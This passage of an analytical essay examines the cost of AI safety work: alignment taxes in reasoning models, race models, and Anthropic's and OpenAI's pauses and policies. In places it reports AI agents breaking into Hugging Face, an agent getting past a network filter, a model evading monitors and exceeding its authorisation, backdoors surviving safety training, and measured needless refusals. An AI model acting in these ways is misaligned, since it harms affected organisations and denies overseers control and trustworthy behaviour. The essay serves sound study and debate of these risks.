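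Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He noted that the products also differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not have been the reason. A company without competitors would still have some incentive to avoid the tax, since a weaker model is worth less to its customers and each day of delay means lost sales.

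*Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes reserving expensive safeguards for the less than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If a safeguard makes a task five times as expensive but applies to only 1% of tasks, the average cost rises by 4%. The saving depends on recognising those tasks in advance. A cheap screen would have to check every task, and any dangerous task it missed would run without the safeguard. Screening seems workable for requests about making viruses, but much less so for an agent that exceeds its instructions halfway through an ordinary job.

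### InstructGPT and the negative tax

By Leike's account, the first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining data into the later training. Most of OpenAI's customers still preferred InstructGPT to models of similar size without RLHF, and Leike thought they probably would even if the older models used much more compute per answer. He therefore describes the alignment tax, the performance lost by aligning a model, as strongly negative for usability. He adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which might carry their own tax.

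In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers found that rewarding a model for each correct step of a mathematical solution worked better than rewarding only a correct final answer. They argued that the method was also safer, because it encourages reasoning that people have approved, and claimed that it therefore had a negative alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes a much broader claim, that alignment has made virtually all frontier models more capable. Its example is GPT-4, which is far more useful than it was before alignment training.

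A raw pretrained model is the wrong baseline for GPT-4, because a company that skipped safety work would probably still train its model to be helpful before selling it. GPT-4's advantage shows that the gains from training a model to follow instructions outweigh any loss in performance. It is little evidence about the effect of training a model to refuse dangerous requests or to behave well when nobody is watching. The mathematics comparison is fairer because it tests two training methods against each other, but the researchers measured only accuracy and argued for the safety gain without measuring it.

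If a safety method truly had a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improved performance, companies would adopt it without persuasion. But it would also advance capabilities, as RLHF arguably did, so a safety researcher who worries about speeding up AI might prefer a method that slightly reduces performance.

### How much reasoning models lose

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a large performance loss from safety training in models trained to reason at length. The researchers trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, a dataset in which every example has the same brief reasoning followed by a refusal, and another on SafeChain, in which the examples contain long reasoning before the refusal. They then tested the models on mathematics and graduate-level science, and used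 a separate program to judge each model's answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal training | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain training | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the model's rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal training then removed nearly all of them, but the model lost more performance than it had gained from learning to reason. Another model, LIMO32B, lost eight points on the science questions after SafeChain training and became no safer.

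Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable in this sequence of training, which they describe as a simplified version of how companies build reasoning models. They trained on safety examples alone, after the reasoning training had finished, whereas DeepSeek, whose R1 model inspired the sequence, reported refining its model's reasoning and harmlessness in the same stage. The safety training took about ten to fifteen minutes on eight processors, a tiny drawback compared with the lasting loss of skill. The test of harm was also rather crude. One of the paper's examples of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word, which a translator might need to know.

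Reviews disagree about whether safety training must reduce performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and reports that a slight loss remains after the remedies it examined. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds reason to measure safety and usefulness together, but not to assume that improving one must reduce the other. The 2025 survey's definition assumes the loss is inevitable, although experiments can test this, and newer training methods have made the loss much smaller.

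One possible reason safety training weakens reasoning is that models learn to imitate somebody else's style of reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had each model restate the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They kept the original example when the restatement rambled or commented on the task. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples lowered the average reasoning score of the smaller model, s1.1-7B, from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the restated examples lowered it only to 48.7%, avoiding about three quarters of the loss. The average safety score, which was 38.3% before any safety training, rose to 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the restated ones. The benefit was much smaller on STAR-1, a dataset whose examples reason carefully from written policies,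 where restating them raised the reasoning score by just 3.4 points.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, the training procedure works out one direction in which to adjust the network's numbers for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, their inner product is negative, and the procedure removes the part of the safety adjustment that would harm reasoning:

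corrected g_s = g_s − (min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

Suppose a network has only two adjustable numbers and reasoning would improve fastest if the first rose, so g_r is (1, 0), while the safety adjustment is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −1, and the corrected safety adjustment is (0, 2). The correction keeps the change to the second number and removes the change to the first, which would have worsened reasoning. The method protects reasoning only approximately, with an error that grows with the square of the step size.

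On average, the reasoning tax almost disappeared. Across tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 65.50 to 64.82, while that of a model with 14 billion rose from 73.35 to 73.84. But the smaller model's score on one of the coding tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The correction explains only part of the result, since without it the smaller model scored about two and a half points lower on one mathematics test and one point lower on the same coding test.

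Needless refusals now made up more of the performance loss. Before safety training, the model refused 4.67% of harmless requests written to look suspicious. Afterwards it refused 47.67%, or 22.33% when Sun and colleagues added harmless examples to the training. Few ordinary requests look so suspicious. If one in twenty did, the extra refusals by the model trained with those examples would affect about 0.9% of all tasks. At the prices in the coding-assistant example, they would cost the company about 1.3 cents a task. The share of suspicious-looking requests could be far higher at a hospital or a security firm, where honest questions often sound dangerous. A study that reported only mathematics scores would miss these refusals.

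Changing the pretraining data may reduce performance less than retraining a finished model does. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text about AI systems to the existing data and reports only a marginal effect on general capability. The paper predicts that developers will adopt methods that fit into their existing training and leave capability largely intact.

These experiments use open models, mostly much smaller than the best commercial ones. Outsiders can rarely compare a commercial model with a version that lacks safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) approximates such versions of four open models by altering their weights to remove the internal signal most closely tied to refusing. It uses them to compare how much performance is lost to safety in different languages, which an English-only test would miss. But removing refusals does not undo everything else that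 safety training changed, so this method may understate the total loss or misattribute part of it.

Studies can also undercount the one-off resources that safety measures require. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures only the training compute needed to correct models' failures. It reports that evaluation took 45–71% of the processor time for models with 3 billion parameters or more, and that the work of finding the failures was not counted. The paper also reports that lost capability is partly recoverable and that capability sometimes improves, which fits the mixed results from reasoning models.

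### A tax that changes with capability

A tax measured on one model may not hold for its successor. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the tax on a dangerous technology as something that varies with its power. Let C be the total investment in capability so far, and S(C) the total investment in safety needed to keep a technology of that power safe. The required tax is then:

t(C) = S(C) / C

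The safety tax is spending on safety as a percentage of spending on capabilities, with both measured in the same units, such as dollars or months of researchers' work. Suppose that safety requires $2 billion when capability spending has reached $20 billion, a tax of 10%. If that money buys a permanent solution, the tax falls to 1% by the time capability spending reaches $200 billion. Fireproof materials are a permanent solution because builders can keep using them in larger buildings. Computer security requires continued work because each new system gives attackers new ways in. If AI safety is like computer security, it might require $40 billion by the time capability spending reaches $200 billion, which would raise the tax to 20%.

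Cotton-Barratt expects most technologies to fall somewhere between these cases, with the required tax peaking and then staying at a lower level indefinitely. A society that could easily meet the long-run tax might still fail at the peak. The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept. For a well-understood problem, reducing the risk further may take only some extra backup. For AI, nobody knows how hard the problem is, so the spending that would keep the risk below 10% may be far from enough to keep it below 1%. *Safety tax functions* adds research costs and running costs together, so the curve also depends on how widely people use the technology.

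Cotton-Barratt thinks the safety tax needed to address existential risk will probably peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superhuman. He expects it to be low while AI is about as able as people, because such a system would struggle to build an independent base of power or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. It might try to influence a laboratory from within, but the staff would be watching for this and would hold most of the physical power.

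Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to have fallen by the time AI is strongly superhuman. By then, researchers and earlier AI systems will have had a lot of practice at aligning powerful systems, and may have found ways to build minds that need little supervision. The dangers should also be clearer to everyone, which would make agreements easier. Before then, AI may automate some kinds of research far sooner than others. Capability research could well be automated first, because its progress is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt admits that safety research might advance faster instead, but the period would still be dangerous because nobody could count on that.

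He is not very confident in this picture, which rests on his judgement without measurements. His case for a low early tax mostly concerns AI systems acting on their own, whereas the engineered virus that Nielsen fears would need only a willing human user. His case also relies on laboratories noticing a system that works against them, and OpenAI has already found that Astra can evade monitors when told to. The expected fall at the end is uncertain too, because it depends partly on advanced systems being wise enough to recognise safe directions for research. One commenter gave superintelligent AI only a 30–40% chance of being philosophically competent without special effort, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Philosophy, unlike mathematics, has few answers that software can check.

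More capable models may already have most of the knowledge they need to refuse well. Xie and colleagues found that ten training examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that the training activated knowledge the model already had. If so, teaching refusals could still require little training as models grow. But Astra's shorter and less revealing reasoning suggests that checking whether a model is aligned may take more effort. People will also need help to judge work they can't evaluate themselves, and Leike noted that the tools for this were still under development.

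A high tax matters less when the system isn't competing for customers, as with the AI systems Leike considers, which do alignment research. If the alignment work for each new model would normally take 1% of that model's development cost, a 1,000% tax would raise it to 11%. A company might pay that even though it could never charge its customers eleven times as much. But this works only if the next model's performance tax is not much higher than the last one's, because otherwise the losses compound with each generation. The tax could also cause an unacceptable delay, even if the expense may be bearable. If alignment research fell behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike regards as a very difficult coordination problem.

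## Why safety-minded companies build frontier models, and their record

A company that accepts a high safety tax risks falling behind its competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that falling behind would be bad for safety as well as for business. In their view, a company needs frontier models, the most capable in existence, to learn how to make such systems safe and to influence how others build them. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be on the cutting edge of capability because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

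### The argument for building

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety research needs large models. The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on them could provide convincing evidence of it. The company adds that somebody also has to build an organisation that can put new findings into real systems quickly.

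Anthropic admitted that this strategy involves a difficult trade-off. Research meant to improve safety could bring dangerous technology into use sooner, but too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since put more emphasis on influencing other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a middle way between refusing to build AI, which would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and building it recklessly fast. Anthropic would show that a careful company can succeed commercially, which would force its rivals to compete on safety too. He calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he means rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and will copy its responsible practices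 if those practices attract staff and customers. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Anthropic also expects others to build powerful AI whatever it does, so it would rather have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. The company calls this strategy "a calculated bet" in a statement quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

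### Whether safety research needs the newest models

Some safety research needs large models, and Christiano's experience with debate is one example. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes how, in 2023, Evan Hubinger and other researchers at Anthropic were building a version of Claude whose secret goal was to say "paperclip" as often as possible. They wanted to know whether RLHF would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, thought ordinary training might destroy it. Hubinger and his colleagues later reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behaviour they had trained into models could survive safety training. It persisted most in the largest models, so tests on small models alone would have understated the problem.

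But a large model doesn't have to be the newest one. A researcher can compare methods across several sizes using year-old models. The concern about systems close to human ability also refers to a fixed level of ability, so a company that stayed a year behind would reach it a year later. The delay would matter if a careless company got there first, before anyone had studied the dangers. This is a good reason for a safety-minded company to stay close to the front, but it doesn't have to lead. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months behind the leader would be studying much the same dangers.

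Amodei's recent writing also weakens Anthropic's 2023 case. He now says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to learn about later dangers to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. If so, the frontier models of 2023 provided fairly little of the knowledge that was supposed to justify building them. Amodei could reply that Anthropic had to build those models to reach the present ones, and that its researchers had to develop their methods on something. That explains why Anthropic needed them, but it leaves open whether safety research required another company at the frontier.

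He also calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for more safety research on existing models, but it weakens the case that safety researchers need the next one.

### The race to the top in practice

Amodei's main evidence for the race to the top comes from recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and does not name the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responded to the second essay in December 2026. He finds the effect encouraging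 but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise whatever they think it values, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

The best-documented example is embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside an AI company with employee-like access. Anthropic committed to them in Amodei's September essay. Altman soon promised OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommended similar steps. Google DeepMind did not endorse Amodei's call for a slowdown.

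It is hard to tell how much of this came from Anthropic's example, because the companies were already under pressure after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. Their employees were also pressing them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter about being able to pace AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

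Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can still influence others from second place. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead to do what it thought was right. His example, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, is that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. This would be a real sacrifice, but both the lead and the loss are Anthropic's own estimates.

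Governments have been harder to influence. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules after Amodei's first essay. The accord followed later that month but is not legally binding. Amodei, who had asked the US Senate for regulation in 2023, asked for legislation in November and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He therefore does not expect the race to the top to be enough.

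Mowshowitz supports most of what Amodei wants in such a law but doubts that companies would obey its spirit. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules and reveals little. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and a separate policy for its real decisions. He also thinks mandatory tests and audits would achieve little unless a bad result had consequences.

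### Whether others would build it anyway

In June 2026, Anthropic argued against pausing alone, saying that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation that society needs (Quartz, 2026). Several well-funded companies in different countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other, which Anthropic said is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

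If the leading companies are only a few months apart, this argument holds for a single pause, because a rival would soon reach the point where Anthropic had stopped. But Anthropic also affects the pace of AI by competing for staff, attracting investment to the industry and giving its rivals a reason to hurry. As with RLHF, it could have brought forward something that others would have built eventually.

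The expectation can also be self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, concludes that the core of the company's business plan is using AI to build better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. If those rivals reason the same way, each speeds up because it expects the others to.

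Amodei also opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a larger lead over China than this argument assumes. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. He presumes the answer is no, because Amodei's other objections to a pause would apply even if China stopped too. Those objections are that AI has great benefits and that Amodei believes people can build it safely.

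Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can do so, or how he would find out if he was wrong. The promise depends on evidence that Anthropic itself expects to be hard to recognise. In 2023 it warned that, until very powerful systems exist, a world in which AI safety is practically impossible might look like one in which it is easy. It has since told investors that its ability to assess safety is significantly limited because models may detect when they are being tested.

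### Commercial pressure

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company has committed to spending more than $500 billion in the coming years, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. To pay for this, it has to keep selling better models. In a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic said new models drive customer demand and that a continuous series of launches is "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down.

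Anthropic's founders control the company and public shareholders have no say in running it, so investors who dislike the cost of safety will have little power to change it. Anthropic still has to keep its customers and pay for its computing power. The founders' control also leaves the public relying heavily on them. In 2023 they were handing control of the board to outside experts with a limited financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz now finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that Anthropic set up for this purpose, and that the trust will take charge only once enough founders have left.

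### Giving outsiders access

Outside researchers can study frontier models without building any. METR, for example, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. Anthropic cited the need for this kind of evidence of danger as a reason for having large models of its own.

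Outside researchers with access to a company's models depend on its consent, and they usually can't retrain a frontier model to see whether a safety method works. Someone also has to build the models they study. METR's example is therefore an argument against founding another frontier company for the sake of research, but it does not show that safety research could do without frontier companies altogether.

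Embedded evaluators are an attempt to give outsiders much fuller access. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes the terms Amodei offered. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulatory supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

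METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 showed how much the exception for sensitive information can matter. Anthropic arranged this work before it promised embedded evaluators, and it treats the two as separate. METR had access to internal data between 12 August and 29 October, including results from unreleased models, and it interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and that, according to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than would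 be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. He also said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, many of which matched his.

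His reason is serious, because a report on what speeds up AI research could itself speed it up. The same concern would apply to much of what embedded evaluators see. Mowshowitz says the promise of employee-like access has already been weakened at Anthropic and OpenAI, because full access is expensive and awkward for companies with trade secrets to protect. METR's independence is also limited. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

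### How companies divide compute and staff

The few available figures on the share of resources that safety-minded companies spend on safety come from the companies themselves. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Soni reports that Anthropic said about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI systems carried out themselves.

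Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. If, for example, another 10% of the compute had served both purposes equally, counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%. But the figures cover only one week, and Anthropic chose the categories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figures as a snapshot, which the company expects to change if the industry agrees to slow down. Anthropic also plans to let embedded evaluators monitor the figures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published comparable breakdowns.

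In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, to work out how to control superintelligent AI. The company pledged to give the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The pledge did not cover compute that OpenAI would acquire later, so it was smaller than it may have sounded. If a company's capacity doubled every year, a fifth of its capacity in the first year would be only 2.5% of its capacity in the fourth.

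OpenAI apparently did not keep even this promise. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given the team the promised share of compute and had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has never published figures that would confirm or refute this. Leike later joined Anthropic.

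Figures on staffing are even scarcer. In November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety, security and related tasks, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He did not say how many people did each kind of work before or after, so the share of staff working on safety remains unknown. Anthropic's draft prospectus also did not state what the company spends on safety research, according to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*.

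### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic said in *Core views* that it planned to commit publicly not to develop models beyond certain levels of capability unless it could meet safety standards. It did so in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. *Semafor* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

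The change fits both Anthropic's view that one company achieves little by pausing alone and the critics' prediction that competition would weaken safety commitments. A company with a large lead can wait without much risk of losing it, so the new policy allows for a pause mainly when pausing would do the company little harm. The old pledge would have made the most difference when a developer feared that a rival would catch up, because that fear leads developers to take risks.

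The new policy replaces the pledge with risk reports and Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Outsiders can criticise the company if it misses a goal, but the goals do not by themselves require it to stop training.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI research and development, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that AI had sped up research this much at Anthropic.

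The new policy still contains thresholds, including one for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

### Pauses and a shelved model

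OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work in 2026, mostly after incidents. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after finding that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had stopped cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Amodei attributed Anthropic's incidents partly to imperfect filtering of faulty training environments, so pausing the riskier environments at least addressed a known cause.

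OpenAI paused work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

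A few days later, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is one of the clearest cases of a company giving up a product for safety, although the account comes from the press and OpenAI has not published the full test results. OpenAI continued the series, and AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

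These decisions show that companies under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes stop. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was ready to resume, and the agents had caused real incidents before the training pauses began.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay, which moved the pretraining of its next model back at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, from theft. Amodei said that no incident had caused this one and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continued, which he admitted would make up for some of the lost time.

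Tech Trenches, a blog critical of AI companies, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which listed such delays among the risks to investors. The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less newsworthy but more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The blog concedes that Anthropic probably postponed something. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

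Six weeks is also short compared with the acceleration that METR found. If Anthropic would otherwise progress at twice its earlier pace, a year that included six weeks of no progress would still average about 1.8 times that earlier pace. With METR's lowest estimate, a speed-up of 1.3 times, the average would be about 1.15 times. Losing six weeks relative to competitors could be more serious if the leading companies are only a few months apart. Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although index funds were also buying the stock for unrelated reasons.

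Amodei announced a second restriction as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may still use it for safety and security research. He wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research, and the case of RLHF shows how much discretion this gives it. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's computing records could check both the waiting period and when pretraining begins, unless Anthropic treated those records as too sensitive to publish.

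## How competition changes the effect of safety research

Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve alignment. If that work goes well, the company will have less reason for caution and may release a more powerful model than it otherwise would have. Economists call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a protective measure has made risky actions safer. Competition can strengthen the effect, because a company that uses the added safety to pursue more capability may overtake its rivals. Researchers use mathematical models of AI races to study when this happens and how much of the benefit of safety research remains.

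### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses its level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

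A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. When µ is small, the teams' capabilities are close together, so a team can overtake its rivals by taking slightly less precaution.

Take two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, and suppose that neither knows how capable anyone is. Both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its precaution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains sε. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, and this loses it ε/2. The team therefore keeps cutting precaution until s falls to one half. In general:

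s = µ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

At this level, neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, so the teams are in a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, and the formula for average payoffs in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team an expected payoff of 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time and its expected payoff would be 0.5, but either could then gain by taking fewer precautions.

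Knowledge changes the result. A team that knows only its own capability, c, chooses s = c / (en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble more. If all capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team must lower its precaution to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, and if the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake. The overall risks of disaster are:

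No team knows any capability: 1 − µ / (en), if µ < en

Each team knows its own: 1 − µn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if µ < en − e + 1

Every team knows them all: 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)), if µ < e

For larger values of µ, the risk is zero when no team knows any capability, and Armstrong and colleagues give separate formulas for the other cases. Putting numbers into the formulas gives these risks:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
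|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Lowering enmity (e) or raising µ always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and the best team is unlikely to be weak when there are many teams. With µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

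The teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build AI. Today's leading companies publish their test results and are often only a few months apart. That looks more like the case where every team knows all the capabilities and the leader is only slightly ahead, and the model predicts very little precaution in that case. But each team in the model chooses only once, while a real company can change course when it sees what its rivals are doing.

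### When a safer method raises the total risk

The teams in this model choose how careful to be, but their safety methods never improve. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore what happens when safety methods do improve. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, by Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, describes a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. Companies can then keep the same performance at lower risk, or move along the new curve to a more powerful and riskier system. Competition pushes them towards the riskier system, which can cancel out the entire reduction in risk.

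The condition for total risk to rise is simple if the risks are small. Let r be the risk per unit of capability and C the capability that developers deploy, so that total risk is about r × C. If a new method changes these to r′ and C′, total risk rises when:

C′ / C > r / r′

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unit of capability carries a 0.2% risk and developers deploy 10 units, for a total risk of 2%. A new method halves the risk per unit to 0.1%. If developers still deploy 10 units, the total falls to 1%. If they deploy 20, it returns to 2%, and if they deploy 25, it rises to 2.5%.

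It may seem odd that a sensible developer would ever go that far. *Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how it can happen even to a laboratory with no rivals. If S is the amount of safety work that others have done, then:

Chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

Laboratory's expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

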